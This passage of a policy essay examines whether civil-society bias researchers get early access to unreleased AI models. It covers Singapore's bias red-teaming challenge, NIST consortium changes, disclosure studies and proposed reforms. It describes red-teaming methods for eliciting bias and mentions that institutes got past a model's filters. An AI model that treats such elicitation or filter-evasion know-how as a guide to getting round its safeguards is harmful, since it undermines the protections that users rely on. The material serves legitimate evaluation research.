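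A more detailed record comes from Singapore, where in November and December 2024 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence on a test devoted entirely to bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports that 54 experts from nine Asian countries took part in person and 308 people took part online. Most of the experts specialized in language, sociology or culture rather than AI.

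The experts helped set the questions before they tested anything. At workshops in October, IMDA asked each expert for at least ten examples of bias from their own country, in English and in a regional language. The experts then voted on which kinds mattered most. Someone working from an American benchmark would probably have missed some of the biases they raised. India's group ranked caste first, and Vietnam's raised prejudice against young people, because Vietnamese culture gives older people more respect.

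The testing also differed from ordinary red teaming in that IMDA told participants to behave like normal users and not to attack the model. It advised against asking for a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable, since that prompt supplies the bias itself. In a better prompt, the user mentioned a new coworker, Nabiki, who might soon become pregnant, and asked how to tell the boss that the company perhaps shouldn't keep her. This tested whether the model could detect the discrimination without help.

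In the in-person round, participants flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained human reviewers accepted 1,335 of them, or about 60%. The online round had almost the same acceptance rate. Gender bias was the largest category of accepted cases in the in-person round, at 26%, followed by bias about race, religion or ethnicity, at 23%.

IMDA found that 86% of the accepted cases took only one prompt, and inferred that bias is easy to elicit. But participants earned three points for a case that took one prompt and one point for a case that took three, so they had good reason to stick to single prompts. IMDA also found that 69% of the accepted cases were in regional languages, which suggests that safeguards work less well outside English. This may be true, but the figure doesn't show how often attempts in each language succeeded. Participants may also have been better at writing subtle prompts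 in their own languages. IMDA partly acknowledged this and called its findings indicative.

The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, one of Meta's Llama models, Cohere's Aya, and SEA-LION, from a Singaporean program. IMDA had agreements with the developers but did not describe any of the models as unreleased. Participants knew the models only by codenames, so that a company's reputation would not influence them.

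The experts in Singapore had much more influence over the questions than OpenAI's recruits did, and the public got a long report on the results. But the project belonged to a government and a non-profit, not to the experts or a developer. IMDA and Humane Intelligence designed the scoring and wrote the report.

IMDA's next exercise dealt with data leaks rather than cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes how more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. IMDA had planned to turn the results of the first challenge into benchmarks for cultural bias, so its work on bias may have continued.

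### The US institute's consortium

Civil-society organizations could also join a consortium that NIST founded alongside the US institute. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was a member when the consortium launched in February 2024. FAS (2024) described a group of more than 200 organizations that would develop methods for evaluating AI systems and making them safer. The membership later passed 280.

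Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work between a federal agency and an outside organization. NIST says the consortium's purpose is to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, and does not mention access to developers' models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give early access to the institute, not the consortium. A civil-society member could therefore help write the instructions for a bias test without getting an unreleased model to run it on. That role is consultation, though it could matter a good deal if developers adopted the resulting standard.

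In early March 2025, a few weeks after Britain dropped bias from its own institute's remit, NIST sent members a revised agreement. The earlier version had encouraged researchers to identify discriminatory behavior in models. Citing a report in WIRED, Smith (2025) writes in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST also told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Smith calls the change short-sighted.

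Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* gives a slightly different account. It describes an instruction to remove the three terms from members' objectives, which sounds more restrictive than a change to a list of skills. On either account, the revision applied to work within the consortium. A university or non-profit could still study fairness on its own, but bias researchers lost official encouragement to do that work with the government's testing body.

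On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its purpose to include promoting American AI technology. One of its six task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. The task group will work on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but NIST's description does not mention discrimination.

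Another task group will look for gaps in the methods for evaluating AI, with input from many types of organization. A bias researcher might have more opportunity to contribute there. NIST invited any organization with relevant technical abilities to apply and said it would admit applicants in the order they submitted complete letters of interest. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

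## Whether civil-society bias researchers are left out

There is no well-documented case of a developer giving a civil-society group an unreleased model for a bias study of the group's own design. The nearest examples are OpenAI's recruited testers, who worked mainly on the company's priorities, and the researchers who used Claude before it went on sale. But the charge that bias researchers are left out could mean several things:

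- A rule keeps them out.
- The rules allow them in, but developers rarely choose them.
- They get access too late, or too little of it.
- Nobody tests models for bias before release.

There is good but incomplete evidence that developers rarely choose civil-society bias researchers for early access. The complaint about late and shallow access is partly right. Few rules exclude civil society as such. The claim that nobody tests for bias is false.

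### What the rules say

Most of the published rules allow civil-society groups to take part. OpenAI's credit program and NIST's consortium both admit non-profits, though Google's Gemini Academic Program does not.

Restrictions on subject matter exclude more people than restrictions on who can apply. The UK institute does not work on bias and the US agreements concern national security, so a professor who studies biased hiring would have no better chance with either institute than an advocacy group would.

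*After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to AI, examined ten programs, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. One of Anthropic's is a verification program for the life sciences. None of the ten programs' names mention fairness, discrimination or civil society. But a name is a poor guide to what a program will fund, and an OpenAI program lists fairness as a topic.

There may also be rules that outsiders can't read, in the unpublished White House framework.

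### How often developers choose them

Brundage and colleagues reviewed external testing as of January 2026 and found that when developers share non-public information with outside testers, the work mostly concerns biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception by the model. They also found that only a few evaluators get early or privileged access, while most use what any customer can use. Part of the review relies on their own experience, but several of them work for the evaluators concerned, so they are likely to know.

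Evaluation organizations set up the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its eight founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, but no civil-rights group.

We don't know how many bias researchers asked for access and were refused. Wan and colleagues looked for similar information in their 2025 transparency index. They checked whether each of 13 developers disclosed special access to its model, and roughly how many users had it in academia, industry, non-profits and government. One significant figure was enough, such as "about 30 non-profits". Only Amazon and IBM met the standard.

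Even those two disclosures count only the people who were given access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe who can apply for credits, but their program pages don't give totals for applications, acceptances or refusals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists the access programs of these companies and several others, and repeatedly marks their terms "not disclosed".

Without such figures, it is impossible to tell whether developers turn bias researchers away or few apply because the programs advertise other subjects. Some bias researchers may also have had early access under confidential contracts. Five of the 13 developers in the index, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outsiders they hire to evaluate risks, but Google, Meta and xAI did not.

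The index measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they offer. It counts five developers as disclosing how researchers can get API credits. OpenAI is not one of them, although it had reopened its program in February 2025.

### Whether access comes too late or is too shallow

Ordinary access is enough for most measurements of bias, including Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment. But Bucknall and Trager warned that it may not be enough to evaluate future models. The researchers they interviewed wanted to understand how a model works as well as observe what it does, which can require seeing and changing its internals.

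The complaint about timing is stronger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones the public can use. A developer could, for example, use such a system to screen its own job applicants for months before outsiders could test it.

Public access also has practical problems. Brundage and colleagues list low request limits, mid-evaluation updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that switch without notice to a weaker version of a model when demand is high. A researcher comparing 3,000 pairs of job applications needs the same model to answer all of them. If the provider switches models halfway through, the switch could cause a gap between the results for Black and White names, at least if the researcher sent one group's applications first.

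### Who tests for bias

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest count of who tests for bias. It covers the reports that developers published with 186 models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. The researchers checked each for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

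They scored each report on each subject from 0 to 3.

| Score | What the report contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | Bias does not come up |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check for bias" |
| 2 | A result with little explanation | A percentage on a named benchmark |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result in context | The test, the settings and what the score means |

Across all seven subjects, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. In a regression, outsiders' evaluations scored higher on every subject, with odds of a higher score about 9 to 106 times those of developers' reports.

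This comparison favors the outside evaluators, though. A developer's report that never mentions bias scores zero, but Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for each subject, so outsiders who never tested for bias don't lower the outside average.

A fairer comparison separates how many developers report a bias test from how well they describe it. About two-thirds of the release reports (125 of 186) contained no bias evaluation. The study's quarterly averages imply that the other 61 scored about 2.1 on bias. Outsiders' bias evaluations of Google's and Anthropic's models averaged 2.8. So most of the difference between developers' and outsiders' scores comes from developers who report no bias evaluation.

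Most of the leading American developers report something on bias. Google averaged 2.0, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, whereas xAI and Alibaba scored zero. Reporting has become less detailed over time. Meta described its bias tests thoroughly for its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest one in the study. The average for all developers fell from around 1.5 in several quarters of 2022 and early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the following quarter, which included only 11 models.

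The scores measure how fully a report describes a test, so a bad test can get a 3 if it is well documented, and a developer that tested for bias but didn't report it gets a 0. The study also classifies developers, but not outsiders, by sector, so it can't show how much of the outside work came from civil society and how much from universities.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at joint evaluations by the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded these evaluations because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Consistent with this, none of the institutes' published tests measured discrimination.

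More recent evidence suggests that developers' published results are hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that there is no standardized data for tracking fairness over time. According to AI News, a trade publication, most of the frontier models in the report's comparison had no published result on fairness benchmarks. Their developers may still have tested for bias. OpenAI, for instance, has its own "first-person fairness" test, which a table of shared benchmarks could easily omit.

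Developers test for bias before release, and OpenAI has recruited outsiders to help. But developers choose the tests and decide what to publish, and outsiders with early access almost never check the results.

### Why developers report so little about bias

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work for model developers, both companies and non-profits. One interviewee from a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

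Another interviewee said companies pay more attention to toxic language because an abusive answer can embarrass them, which makes it a corporate risk to manage, while bias has less to do with reputation. Consistent with this, half of the release reports included some evaluation of sensitive content, compared with a third for bias.

Ten interviews are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not represent smaller organizations or most of the world. Still, the interviewees had little reason to invent such unflattering explanations. None of the reasons above is that bias researchers are unqualified or that giving them access would be unsafe, so a defense of the present arrangements has to rest on other arguments.

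### The case for testing dangerous abilities first

Some misuse can't be reversed. If a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, that person still has them after the developer withdraws the model. But when a developer discovers a bias, it can usually correct the model for later users. If only a few outsiders can test a model before release, it makes sense to have them look first for harms that a later correction can't undo.

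A defender of bias research can point out that correcting the model does nothing for the people it has already harmed. An applicant who lost a job to a biased screening tool does not get the job when the developer fixes the model. Bias therefore deserves some early testing, but this argument doesn't show that it deserves as much as weapons risks, since a weapon could kill thousands of people at once.

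Security clearance is a weaker argument for excluding bias testers, because they do not need to see the government's classified benchmarks for hacking ability. It would be reckless to show those benchmarks to every non-profit that asked, but the only secret a bias tester needs access to is the model itself. OpenAI has protected unreleased models by having the testers it recruits sign non-disclosure agreements.

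The setting in which people use a model matters more. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees called bias "very contextual", and the researchers agree that it is hard to pin down in a model that has no particular use yet. In hiring, for example, the employer's instructions, the job description and the way applicants are ranked can all change the result. A bias researcher may therefore learn more from the finished hiring tool than from an unfinished general model. When Michael Birtwistle objected to the UK institute's change of remit, The Independent quoted him as worried about bias in "AI applications". Outsiders can often test these applications once they are on the market.

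Reuel and colleagues nevertheless think it useful to measure bias in the underlying model, as a rough warning of bias that may appear later. Hundreds of companies may build products on one model. If that model gives certain names lower scores in a simple test, each company has a reason to check its own product, and the developer can tell them so at launch.

Charnock and colleagues warn that giving outsiders more access could strain a developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and protect confidential information. Evaluators are also short of staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and report that evaluators choose projects partly by how risky the system is likely to be.

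This would justify limiting the number of bias researchers admitted before each launch, but not excluding them all, because a standard hiring test is mostly automated and takes little of a developer's time.

Early access could also make bias researchers less independent. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that independent testers are more numerous than those under contract to a developer, bring more perspectives, have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly to new problems. It also criticizes policy debates for concentrating on testing before release and overlooking independent testers' work. A civil-society group that saw a model early would probably also give up some of its freedom to publish.

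### The case for letting bias researchers in early

A developer can correct a fault more easily before release. No customer's software depends on the model's current behavior yet, and the developer doesn't have to notify or compensate anyone. If the correction makes the model worse at something else, the developer can discover this in private.

But "before release" often means a few days or weeks before, when training is almost over. A developer that learns about a bias ten days before launch may only have time to add an instruction not to discriminate, and Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions failed in realistic hiring tasks. A thorough fix would require finding the bias earlier. The outside teams that OpenAI now admits during training would be better placed to do that, but they study misaligned behavior.

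Filters can also hide a bias. If a tester asks a public model which of two nurses deserves a promotion and the model refuses to compare them, the tester does not learn which nurse it would have picked. A customer who words the request differently, or who trains the model further for use in a hospital, may still get a biased answer. A version with reduced safeguards would let the tester see which nurse the model picks.

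The hidden preference would harm nobody if the filter always worked, but filters often fail, as both institutes found when they attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is therefore sensible to test the public version to see what users experience now, and the unfiltered version to see what they might experience if the filter fails or the developer loosens it.

Public models change, and developers eventually withdraw them, but this is a weaker argument for early access than it seems, because unreleased models, such as the early o1 that the government institutes tested, change even more. Keeping old versions available, as Bucknall and Trager recommended, would help researchers most after release.

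The most persuasive argument is that developers choose who gets access. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. A developer can also leave critics out without openly refusing them, by continuing to invite people whose work causes it less trouble.

The choice of testers also affects what they find. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research showing that testing can miss subtle stereotypes and the problems of the most stigmatized groups when testers all have similar backgrounds or organizers ignore who they are. Such testing could miss problems like the caste bias that Indian experts raised in Singapore. Similarly, Wan and colleagues write that developers' lists of risks may be narrower than those civil society or policymakers would draw up.

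Early access solves this problem only if someone other than the developer chooses the testers. Otherwise a company could invite one friendly fairness expert and claim to have consulted the field.

### The same bias, found a month early or a month late

Suppose a new chatbot gives advice to people who describe chest pain. A researcher sends it thousands of messages that differ only in whether the patient is a man or a woman. She finds that it wrongly tells women to wait for an ordinary appointment instead of going to the hospital two percentage points more often than it tells men. If 10,000 women a day ask about symptoms like these, about 200 of them get worse advice because of the bias.

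The harm depends on when she finds the bias and how long the developer takes to fix it. The table assumes the developer launches on schedule and starts fixing the bias the day she reports it.

| Time needed for the fix | Women affected if she finds it 30 days before release | Women affected if she finds it 30 days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0 | 10,200 |
| 6 weeks | 2,400 | 14,400 |

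If the fix takes three weeks, the late discovery leaves the bias in place for 51 days (30 before she finds it and 21 of repairs). If it takes six weeks, even the early discovery comes 12 days too late for the fix to be ready, unless the developer delays the launch.

Supporters of early access base their whole argument on this. More than 10,000 women got worse advice only because the researcher had to wait, and the delay in treatment could have been fatal for a few of them. The claim that bias is reversible fails in this case because repairing the model doesn't undo the missed heart attacks.

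Someone who would prioritize other tests can make three replies. First, the researcher might not have found the bias early. If only one team has access before release, and it has a one-in-four chance of thinking to test chest pain, the expected benefit with a three-week fix falls from 10,200 women to about 2,550. After release, hundreds of researchers and doctors can look for the bias. Second, the launch may not have made anything worse. If the chatbot's previous version had the same bias, women would have received the same bad advice even without the new one. Third, the developer may adjust the model after the early test. The AI Index notes that improving one aspect of a model, such as safety or privacy, can damage another, such as accuracy or fairness. A late safety adjustment might remove the bias or increase it, so somebody would have to repeat the test at launch anyway.

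These replies lower the estimated benefit of early testing but don't eliminate it. Even the expected 2,550 women would justify a test that costs a few thousand dollars. The example also suggests that early testers should check advice about emergencies, where one bad answer can do permanent damage, before a chatbot's tendency to write stereotyped short stories.

### Publishing who gets access

The easiest reform would be for developers to publish their criteria for choosing testers, along with a yearly table of applications, acceptances and refusals by subject and type of organization. The European code already calls for signatories to publish criteria for the evaluators who get free access after release. The table would take a company little work and would show whether bias researchers are turned away or don't apply.

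However, publishing criteria doesn't create more places for testers. It might bring many more applications for staff to read, and a company could write criteria that only its current partners meet. Publishing small numbers could also identify a tester that wants to stay anonymous for security reasons. Rounding the numbers, as Wan and colleagues allow, would mostly prevent this.

### An independent body to allot places

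Someone other than the developer could choose the testers. The "auditor of auditors" described by Brundage and colleagues could do this, though they do not propose that role for it. It could use the accreditation program they suggest, which would include endorsements for particular specialties. Each developer might reserve two places per major release for accredited applicants chosen by this body, with at least one place going to someone from outside universities and companies.

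This would address the complaint that developers avoid critics, but it is the most expensive option. The body would need staff who understand both discrimination and AI security, and it would have to decide quickly because developers often give testers only days. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry levy, insurer payments and pooled funds run by regulators as possible ways to fund audits, but say there is little evidence yet about which works best.

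Developers would also have to agree, or a law would have to compel them. They could reasonably worry about leaks, although Charnock and colleagues consider these unlikely. The body could become too close to the industry. One person interviewed by Reuel and colleagues warned about this and wanted governments to work with technical experts who don't necessarily come from companies.

### A bias module in existing tests

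A less ambitious plan would use the testers who already have access.

1. Bias specialists from civil society and universities write a set of paired test cases, such as job applications, requests for medical advice and loan decisions. They keep some of the cases secret so that developers can't train on them.
2. An evaluator that already has the unreleased model runs the cases, both with and without safeguards.
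3. The developer receives the results before launch.
4. The specialists repeat the test on the public model and publish both sets of results.

A module the size of the hiring audit priced earlier would cost less than $6,000, even if the developer charged for it. The specialists would not handle the unreleased model, so the developer would not have to vet anyone new.

It would be hard to find an evaluator to run the module. Neither government institute has a remit that obviously covers bias. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and it works on other risks. A developer could make the module a condition of one of its contracts, but the developer would then be paying for the test and perhaps reviewing the results.

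A fixed module would also miss biases that nobody has written a test for, and a badly designed one could do harm. Reuel and colleagues point out that a test with only two genders leaves out non-binary people, and that an average can hide a problem affecting, say, older Black women. Another AI model usually has to score open-ended answers, but in a joint exercise by national AI institutes, described in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, automated scorers disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A module that worked well in English could give misleading results in those languages.

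### Help for testers after release

Some researchers accept that most bias research will happen after release and propose other ways to make it easier. Several, including Reuel and colleagues, want a "safe harbor", a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its models in good faith. This would help someone who has to send a model racist prompts to learn how it responds. Hackers might claim the same protection, so Brundage and colleagues would limit it to testers who follow established good practice.

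*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues that most people who can run large-scale expert tests work for AI companies, and proposes public red-teaming exercises that include other groups. These exercises could bring in people who have experienced discrimination, but the work can be hard on them. *Dark and Bright Side* cites earlier research in which red teamers found the work taxing and felt that the AI was evaluating them. Organizers would therefore have to pay for the kind of support Ahmad and colleagues recommend.
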